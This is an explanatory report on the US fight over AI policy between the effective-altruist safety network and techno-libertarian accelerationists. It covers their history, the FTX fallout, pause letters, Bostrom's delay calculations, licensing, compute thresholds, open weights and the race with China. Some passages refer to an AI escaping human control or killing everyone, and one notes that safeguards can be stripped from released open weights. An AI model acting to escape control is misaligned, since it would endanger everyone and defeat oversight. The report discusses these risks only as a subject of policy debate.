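# Effective altruists, techno-libertarians and the fight over AI policy

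## The two networks and the dispute between them

Since late 2022, two loose networks with roots in Silicon Valley have fought over how governments, especially the US government, should treat artificial intelligence. One grew largely out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Members of this network think advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and they want binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The other network consists of investors, founders, writers and officials who believe that markets and fast technical progress serve people better than regulation does. They want companies to build AI quickly and governments to regulate it lightly.

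This report calls the first group the "AI safety network", since many of its members have nothing to do with EA, and the second the "techno-libertarian network", though that name fits loosely. Neither has a membership list. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for new AI journalists, Justen counts people as a tribe when they see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core assumptions about it, feel some camaraderie, and use common infrastructure such as events, funders and online forums. That test is reasonable, and it includes people who would deny belonging. Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from the largest EA-linked funder, which could affect how the primer describes that funder's opponents.

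### From malaria to machine intelligence

EA began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating ethics like a math problem and working out the good done per dollar. Adherents often rank causes by how much value a solution would create, how far extra resources would go towards it, and how little other people already spend on it. The method isn't tied to a particular cause. Early on, it led adherents to favour work against extreme poverty and diseases such as malaria, and many also took up the welfare of farm animals.

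Effective altruists moved AI up their list of priorities because of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. If people not yet born matter as much as the living, and there may be vastly more of them, then the loss from an event that ended humanity would go far beyond the lives it cut short, and even a small cut in its probability would be very valuable. AI risk also looked neglected, because for decades almost nobody worked on it.

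The worry about AI itself came from outside EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had been writing about how to build a benevolent machine intelligence since 2001, and the online forum that grew from Yudkowsky's blog, LessWrong, became the meeting place of the "rationalists", a community devoted to clear thinking and wary of cognitive bias. EA's main funder took some persuading. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Four years later, as Justen recounts, Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI an official focus of its grants. (It took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025.)

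The movement's members shifted toward AI risk more slowly, and only partly. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that global health and poverty clearly led in 2015, and that the priority respondents give to AI risk has risen steadily since the question first appeared. But *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* shows that global poverty was still in the top group, alongside AI risk and biosecurity, in the 2022 survey of about 3,000 people. "Effective altruist" and "person who fears AI" are therefore not synonyms, and many people who fear AI have never had any contact with the movement.

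### What FTX did to the name

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of EA's largest donors. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes him as the movement's standard bearer. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, from December 2022, is the best early measure of the damage inside the movement. Its 1,312 respondents recalled an average drop of about half a point, on a ten-point scale, in their satisfaction with the community. Some 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders. New concerns about EA's central organisations were more common (58%) than new concerns about its principles (25%). Respondents who prioritised long-term causes such as AI risk were less troubled than those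 who prioritised poverty. These figures may well understate the harm, because the sample leaned towards committed members and people who had already left in disgust were unlikely to respond.

Behaviour changed more than opinion did. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022, and the EA newsletter went from gaining nearly 300 subscribers a month to losing about 150. The general public barely noticed. Few Americans had heard of EA, and about 99% of those who had did not mention FTX when pollsters asked them about EA in early 2023.

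Participation in the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, according to the organisation's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). This is the organisation's assessment of its own work, but it has some outside support. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* relays a Financial Times report in which the head of Giving What We Can says it has "more than recovered", helped by new AI wealth.

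The most politically important finding of the 2022 survey is probably that about 38% of respondents said they were now less likely to associate themselves publicly with EA. Calling oneself merely "EA-adjacent" became common enough that a member of the Centre's staff mocked it in an April Fools' post. A job candidate told the same staff member that they had avoided anything that would put EA on their CV. After FTX, then, a person's silence about the label is weak evidence that they have no ties to EA.

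### Where the techno-libertarians come from

Both networks descend from the Extropians, a mailing list that in the mid-1990s gathered people who wanted technology to remove political and biological limits on human life. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and in 1998 was calling for the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence takes off, to arrive as fast as possible. Other members included Nick Bostrom, later the philosopher of existential risk, and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky, the man most responsible for the warnings about AI, also helped start the race to build it. In 2010 he introduced Legg and fellow founder Demis Hassabis to the libertarian investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks made the first major investment in their company.

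The techno-libertarian side also drew on an older Silicon Valley tradition. Programmers fought for the right to export encryption code when US law treated it as a munition, and open-source developers resisted any limit on who might use their software. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes what followed. The Obama administration and most of the press admired the industry until 2016, but politicians and journalists turned on it after Trump's first victory, and people in tech went looking for a philosophy. Some took up "progress studies", which the economist Tyler Cowen and the founder Patrick Collison launched in 2019, calling for the study of how societies advance. Others read anti-democratic bloggers and drifted to the New Right. Thiel backed J. D. Vance for the Senate in 2022.

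Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared that May. Its pseudonymous founders wanted AI developed as fast as possible and chose the name as a jab at EA. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. Investors including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. The movement was partly a joke, and an informal poll of followers on Twitter split about evenly between left and right. The founders repeatedly said they supported technical work to make AI reliable.

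The partisan turn came in 2024. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump that July, and after the election Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Venture capitalists expected looser merger rules, among other things. According to Justen, fewer people now call themselves e/acc than at the peak in 2024 because the "tech right", the Trump-allied part of the network, absorbed its spirit.

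| | AI safety network | Techno-libertarian network |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and thinkers | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill | Marc Andreessen, Guillaume Verdon, Peter Thiel |
| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | – |
| Funders and investors | Coefficient Giving (Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna) | Andreessen Horowitz, Garry Tan |
| Companies | Anthropic (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | Meta, Nvidia |
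| Advocacy groups | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute | e/acc (an online movement) |
| Politicians and officials | Scott Wiener | David Sacks, Emil Michael |
| Election groups | Public First | Leading the Future |

OpenAI fits neither network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future.

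### Why people dispute the labels

Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, joined the safety side in 2023, but not through EA. As the coalition grew, its concerns expanded to include job loss, child safety and the concentration of power. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which attacks both EA and e/acc, argues that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. Nobody has counted them, but the claim is hard to doubt given how small EA is.

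Some of the sharpest criticism of EA now comes from people who fear AI as much as its members do. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accuses the movement of having grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to machines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a related criticism of utilitarians inside those companies.

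Anthropic is the hardest case because the answer depends on whether one asks how its leaders describe themselves or whether EA shaped the company. Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist, and the company plays down the connection. Yet Time magazine found deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and more than 60 current and former employees have signed the 10% pledge. Safety advocates are split over the company. Many around Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, while many around Coefficient Giving see a cautious company whose place at the frontier lets it do safety research and warn about the risks.

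The picture of EA as hostile to technology is also doubtful. Justen describes the typical safety advocate as generally pro-tech and fond of riding in driverless taxis. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, say that many people on the existential-risk side lean towards techno-libertarianism or national security hawkishness. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, knows that world from the inside, but this is an impression rather than a count. EA has a libertarian streak, but 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey were on the left, so libertarians are not a majority.

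"Libertarian" is also an awkward label for the tech right. Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, and Musk's SpaceX sell heavily to the Pentagon, and his car company, Tesla, grew with the help of a federal loan and tax credits for its buyers. The group also accepts federal power when it serves its aims. In December 2025 Sacks stood beside Trump as he signed an order that threatened to sue states over their AI laws and withhold broadband money from them. Opposition to rules on AI unites the tech right and explains its conduct better than a general dislike of the state does. Musk fits neither label. He signed a 2023 call to pause AI development and has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20%, but he also backed the accelerationists' candidate.

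### The other camps

Most of the people involved in the fight over AI policy are neither effective altruists nor techno-libertarians. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts AI politics into six groups: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists and pragmatists.

AI ethics researchers study existing harms, such as biased facial recognition, surveillance and the treatment of the workers who label training data. Prominent figures include Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. They want regulation too, but many of them distrust the safety network. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from this camp. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, its members objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and ignored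 damage the industry was already doing. The same scholars call the two communities "overlapping", and Arnold and Toner listed policies that both could support, including independent audits, public tracking of AI incidents and clear liability for developers. Arnold and Toner thought the feud was weakening opposition to industry lobbyists.

Left populists care more about who controls AI than about the technology. Gage includes tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors in this group, with Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as their election groups. They often side with the safety network in elections, but this does not mean they approve of it. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) treats EA as a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted anyway. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*,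 Maréchal (2026) criticizes the belief in coming superintelligence itself, calling it cult-like and objecting that people now treat conclusions drawn from it as settled fact. On this view, the two networks are rival branches of one creed. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had already coined the acronym TESCREAL for the bundle of ideologies they believe the branches share.

MAGA populists belong to Trump's base. The broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri are among the best known. They fear for jobs, children and religious life, and they distrust large tech companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* admits that their proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on labour. They often call for limits on minors' use of chatbots and on new data centres. Hausenloy (2025) separates religious traditionalists, who see building "machine gods" as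 close to heresy, from workers who remember what globalisation did to manufacturing towns.

In Gage's scheme, pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. They are distinct from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as transformative but "normal", like electricity. Many people read the two researchers' work, but according to Justen, their position has no organised following.

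Observers disagree about how to divide the camps. Hausenloy counts national security hawks, who want to beat China, as one of three main factions around Trump. Justen denies that they form a camp, because nearly everyone in Washington invokes China, often to support contradictory policies. Safety advocates cite China to defend strict controls on chip exports, while the tech right cites it to argue for selling more chips abroad. Any claim that "the safety side" or "the accelerationists" won something therefore depends partly on how one defines the camps.

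### Dates and terms

- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes the risks of advanced AI an official focus of its grants.
- **May 2022:** Pseudonymous writers launch e/acc.
- **November 2022:** FTX goes bankrupt; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March–May 2023:** The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill.
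- **November 2024:** Trump wins the presidency with support from the tech right.
- **July 2025:** The Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI regulation, 99–1.
- **August 2025:** Investors and OpenAI's president launch Leading the Future.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **September 2026:** Defense Department officials attack EA by name, and Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax.
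- **November 2026:** AI money faces its first test in a general election.

The 2025 entries concern preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must disclose their donors. Dark money is political spending by groups, usually nonprofits, that do not have to disclose their donors. It can easily reach super PACs, because a nonprofit can give to one and be listed as the donor.

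Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry, or a few firms in it, instead of the public. Accelerationists accuse Anthropic of this, and regard its talk of safety as a way to burden small companies and open-source developers. A firm can also capture policy by blocking strict rules.

### Four meanings of influence

Arguments about which network has more power often go wrong because "influence" covers several things that need different evidence.

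Access means that officials take someone's calls, accept their invitations or hire their people. It is the easiest kind of influence to document. According to Hausenloy, it is common knowledge in Silicon Valley that a visiting senator's first dinner is a fundraiser hosted by Andreessen or Sacks. But a senator who attends can still vote against the host's position.

Agenda-setting means getting officials to treat a subject as something they must decide about. The safety network clearly did this in 2023, when an idea once confined to a handful of bloggers and academics reached senior federal officials. It succeeded partly because ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for everybody. But attention is easier to get than legislation. By August 2024, as Arnold and Toner pointed out, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and passed almost none of them.

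Changing a bill's text is a narrower form of influence. Researchers can compare the clauses added, removed or shortened between drafts with what each lobby asked for. A match is suggestive at best, because several groups may have asked for the same edit, and sponsors trim bills to win votes even when no one lobbies them.

The strongest claim about a network's influence is that it changed an outcome, because this means a vote or veto would have gone differently without the network's efforts. In July 2025 the Senate rejected the tech right's moratorium on state AI laws 99–1, even though the tech right had an ally in the White House. Safety advocates opposed the moratorium, but so did many others, from Bannon and Hawley to Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, so it is very hard to tell whether the advocates' work changed the result. Five months later Trump's executive order gave the tech right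 part of what the Senate had refused. The order relied on lawsuits and funding threats, and left the state laws themselves on the books.

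## What each side argues in its own writings

Both networks publish a great deal, so the reasons they give are easy to check. Their founding texts have a surprising amount in common.

### The argument from the far future

The philosophical case for the safety side owes much to a seven-page paper. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with stars shining on empty space and asks how many lives their energy could support instead. He estimates that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it puts off settling the local supercluster of galaxies, even if all those people are biological. That sounds like a case for haste, and Bostrom says as much before rejecting it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while policy can speed up or slow down technology by decades at most. A short delay therefore wastes very little of the future, and extinction wastes all of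 it. By his reckoning, a cut of one percentage point in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years. (One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.)

His conclusion depends on counting people who never come to exist as a loss, valuing the distant future nearly as much as the present, and knowing which actions lower the risk.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) consider the same unused energy and conclude that civilisation should hurry. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates an earlier e/acc post, by a user called "swarthy", to 31 May 2022, but Jezos and bayeslord give the reasoning step by step. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to capture energy and disperse it. In their account, this process produces life, because organisms that copy themselves use up energy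 faster, and intelligence, because it helps organisms find resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources towards the useful ones. They argue that regulators see only part of this system, understand it through crude models, and suppress the variety that lets it adapt when they try to control it. They conclude that people should help the process along.

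That last step is the weakest, because nature's tendency toward something is no reason to promote it. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, with a story about a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because her body will nourish younger organisms. The argument about regulators is better, and it doesn't depend on the physics. It resembles Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. But markets correct mistakes when customers stop buying a bad product, which would be too late if the mistake were a catastrophe that killed them.

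Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and Jezos expects minds to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Few of the movement's business allies say anything like that in public.

### The public case in 2023

Unlike Bostrom and the e/acc founders, the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) were writing for legislators. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading lab did. They quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power behind new models, and said that point had come. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. According to The New Atlantis, they also asked for new systems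 of auditing and certification. Within days the institute had to explain, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), that it did not want to ban all AI research or systems already on the market.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from that May, is a single sentence calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It names no policy, so signing it committed nobody to supporting a particular law, which helps to explain who signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing it, lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta. The organisers wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared the worry.

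Some demands have since become stricter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Bostrom adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. Most of the safety network's proposals for legislation are far milder.

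Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known reply, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), in June 2023. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told an interviewer a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. In his essay, Andreessen rejects four fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. On extinction, he argues that AI isn't alive and so has no goals, and he asks what evidence could disprove the prediction.

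The point about goals doesn't address what safety researchers fear. A chess program isn't alive either, yet it reliably finds moves that thwart its opponent, and the researchers worry about a far more capable system pursuing an objective nobody intended. The question about evidence was good in 2023, when the warnings relied heavily on theory and the signatories of the extinction statement had named no test that would show the danger was near. But Andreessen spends more of the chapter on his opponents' psychology than on their reasoning, and compares them to an apocalyptic cult. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, complains in notes on the essay that Andreessen never really addresses the question.

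Four months later, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for a 60-year campaign against technology, and included Jezos and bayeslord among the patron saints of techno-optimism. Yet unlike Jezos and bayeslord, he also insisted that machines work for people and that people will always be the masters of machines.

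### Lives saved and lives lost

Andreessen's remark about murder points to a real harm from delay that can be estimated. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million of them. On the other side, Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and a year's delay put off its arrival by a year, 62 million more people would die. The two figures are close, so the comparison depends heavily on the assumptions.

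| Whose lives count, and what AI does for medicine | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now; AI prevents all deaths | 62 million lives | About 0.76 percentage points |
| People alive now; AI prevents one death in ten | 6.2 million lives | About 0.076 points |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | One-billionth of the future | 0.0000001 points |

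Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it would remove. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it. That is two percentage points, or 164 million expected lives, and waiting is worthwhile even if AI would end all death. If the risk starts at 5%, removing a tenth of it saves 41 million expected lives. Waiting then loses more lives than it saves if AI would end all death, but is still clearly worthwhile if AI would prevent only one death in ten. If research achieves nothing, or careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the delay does only harm.

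Someone who cares only about people alive today can still favour a pause, provided the risk of extinction from AI is substantial and the pause reduces it. In this calculation, counting future people changes the answer only when a delay adds little safety or when AI would greatly improve medicine, although people often describe the dispute as one about future generations. Andreessen opposes a pause mainly because he puts the risk of extinction at roughly zero.

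Bostrom does this calculation much more carefully in a 2026 paper, for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that if it succeeds, people will die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any risk up to 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

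Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Governments and companies could also wait, so the more useful results concern timing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these best waiting times, assuming that people value all future years equally:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
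|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits come in between.

These numbers come from a simple rule that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*d* − *e*) ÷ (*d* + *s*), where *d* is the current yearly death rate, *e* is the death rate after a successful launch, and *s* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. At that point, waiting longer would lose as much through deaths during the wait as it would gain through extra safety.

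The best launch date depends heavily on *d*, the yearly death rate. Bostrom assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, which gives a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. But about 62 million of 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 1 in 130, because most people are not old. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom's rate makes it best to launch once the risk falls to about 19%. The real rate lowers that threshold to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait grows from eight months to about a decade. No single rate is quite right, since the population ages during the wait, but the model clearly exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

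Bostrom also tests other assumptions. If people discount future years by 3% annually, a 50% risk that never falls becomes a reason never to launch. If an effective treatment for ageing were coming without superintelligence, a 50-year delay might make sense. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

He advises moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before deploying it. He expects safety work to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

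The paper caused some dismay on the safety side. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats it as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has an obvious interest in the question, sums up its message in *Import AI 445* (2026) as "we should go for it". But Bostrom had not changed sides, since he already wrote in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive, or who will exist anyway, should put more weight on speed. The 2026 paper works out that case and sets aside the one about future generations. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the conclusion is very sensitive to this choice and that few readers would realise it. The subtitle includes the words "for existing people", but the abstract's confident tone makes the limitation easy to forget.

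Who decides whether to deploy AGI also matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that gambles with risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks. A company might therefore respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

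### Licensing and liability

The safety side argues for licensing on the grounds that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. A regulator would examine a powerful model before the developer trained or released it, much as regulators examine new drugs. Andreessen replies that misuse, such as hacking the Pentagon or making a bioweapon, is already a crime. He wants governments to prosecute criminals and to use AI for defence. His plan makes more sense for fraud, where police can catch the offender and courts can compensate the victim, than for an engineered pandemic or an accident with no criminal to prosecute.

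Liability is a compromise. A developer that must pay for the damage its model does has a reason to be careful, and officials don't need to know in advance what careful development looks like. Critics reply that a general-purpose tool has uses its maker cannot foresee, and that nobody sues the makers of word processors over forged letters. The safety side is more troubled that no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, which makes the threat of a lawsuit least effective against the worst outcomes. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters but not with extinction.

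Neither idea has got far in the United States. No federal agency licenses frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. California and New York have since passed milder laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Thresholds of training compute

Any such rule must specify which models it covers. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a popular threshold because regulators can know it before anyone has tested the model. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need expensive chips in big data centres, and small companies and university labs fall well below the threshold. The signatories of the pause letter used a rough version of this idea when they set the threshold at GPT-4.

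Accelerationists dislike thresholds because officials would be using one simple number to govern a complicated system. Jezos and bayeslord make the same kind of argument against top-down control in general. Andreessen also thinks real enforcement would require a world government to monitor every computer. That is true of a total ban on AI but much less true of a rule for a few dozen giant data centres.

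More seriously, compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only about 10^25 two years later and would fall below a fixed limit. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. A threshold therefore works better as a trigger for closer inspection than as a measure of risk, and lawmakers have to keep revising it.

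Several governments have adopted thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's current law also uses 10^26 and puts heavier duties on companies with large revenues.

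### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. The safety side therefore sees publishing the weights of a dangerous model as irreversible. The argument applies only to models above some level of ability, and many safety researchers use open models in their own work.

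Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever". He argues that free models let students learn, put pressure on big companies and prevent a small elite from controlling what machines may say. He also thinks a ban would fail, because AI consists of maths and code that anyone can study. The benefits he lists are real. He is right that the knowledge is public, but training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips, which few organisations can afford. A government can therefore influence what those organisations publish, though it can do very little once a model has been released.

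The argument over freely available models depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. In computer security, both can use a model, and defenders can fix the flaws it finds. In biology, the balance may be worse for defenders, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software patch, which can spread in a day. Neither the pause letter nor Andreessen's essay estimates this balance, although most of the dispute depends on it.

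For now, American policy favors open models. No general federal rule stops a company from publishing its models' weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to do so. The EU exempts open models from some duties unless it classes them as a systemic risk. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so an American restriction alone would now achieve less than it would have in 2023.

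### The race with China

Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He believes China's rulers see the technology as a tool for controlling their population and mean to export it. He proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." The China argument is probably the accelerationists' most effective one in Washington, because it persuades people who have no interest in free markets or the thermodynamics of civilisation.

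Safety advocates reply that a race only makes sense if the winner keeps control of the AI it builds. If an AI that escaped control would harm everyone, whichever country built it, then building it first is valuable only if it stays under control. Andreessen's reasoning holds up if the risk of disaster is 1%, but at 50%, a deal that reduced the risk could be worth more to both governments than winning.

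But such a deal would have to work even if the parties distrusted each other. The pause letter called for a "verifiable" halt, which left that problem unsolved. Inspectors could probably find huge data centres, but they would struggle to detect better algorithms, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well.

Andreessen wants America to stay ahead of China, but he also wants American developers to publish their models freely, which lets Chinese companies download them. These aims are in tension because a country cannot easily deny its rival a technology while giving it away. His answer may be that he wants American AI to dominate inside China too.

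No treaty limits frontier AI. Since October 2022, the United States has relied on export controls to keep advanced chips from China. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the chips Nvidia could previously sell there.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Andreessen's best-known argument about regulation is that some of its supporters would profit from it. He adapts a model that the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. Yandle noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists made the moral case, and bootleggers profited from a day without legal competition. Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition and applies it to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could end the world, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government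 shut out start-ups and open-source rivals.

He adds that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law, after which the biggest banks grew even larger. That is weak evidence, because the banks could have grown for other reasons, and they lobbied against much of the law. But the model does predict that large AI companies will want strict rules and small ones will oppose them.

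In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Microsoft also supported licences. Meta did not; it was giving away its models' weights and had more to lose from licensing than its rivals did. Small companies and their investors were alarmed. The New Atlantis reported that some observers already suspected the big labs of seeking regulatory capture.

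The prediction has mostly failed since then. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, even though the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Anthropic gave it cautious support after winning amendments. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A few months later OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz were funding the same super PAC network, Leading the Future.

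Anthropic still partly fits the model because it is large and supports binding rules. In October 2025, David Sacks accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. A rich company can hire compliance staff more easily than a growing rival can, and Anthropic's support for strict chip controls also hurts its Chinese competitors. But the state laws it has backed apply to Anthropic itself and spare most start-ups, which makes them an unlikely way to limit competition.

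Andreessen was right to be suspicious of the proposals that big companies favoured in 2023, but his objection has less force against some safety laws. A licence lets officials keep newcomers out, so incumbents have good reason to try to influence those officials. They have far less reason to do so when a law requires developers to publish a safety plan but exempts small ones.

Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to promote AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". By the same test, Andreessen would be a bootlegger for light regulation, because his fund owns shares in AI companies. Jacobs points out that Andreessen never considers his own interests, even though he ends the essay by boasting about the AI engineers his firm backs.

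### The case against both sides

The AI ethics researchers who objected to the pause letter think the debate focuses on the wrong problems. In their reply to the letter, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two fellow critics of large language models said companies were exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted firms to disclose their training data and be accountable for what they release. Gebru had also criticized e/acc, calling its followers' "fanaticism + god complex" exhausting.

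On this view, people who predict that AI will bring doom and those who predict abundance help the same companies. Both groups describe the product as almost unimaginably powerful, which attracts investors. Both also talk about what AI will do, even though people at particular companies decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Citation Needed calls the two philosophies a thin veneer on the industry's "same old impulses".

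In 2023 critics could reasonably doubt that language models would ever do serious intellectual work, but they can no longer dismiss very capable AI as science fiction. In February 2026, the issue of Clark's newsletter that discussed Bostrom's paper also reported AI systems solving frontier mathematical proofs. But the critique's arguments about responsibility do not depend on AI being weak. If anything, they matter more when it is strong, because a company with a powerful system can harm more people and more easily escape blame.

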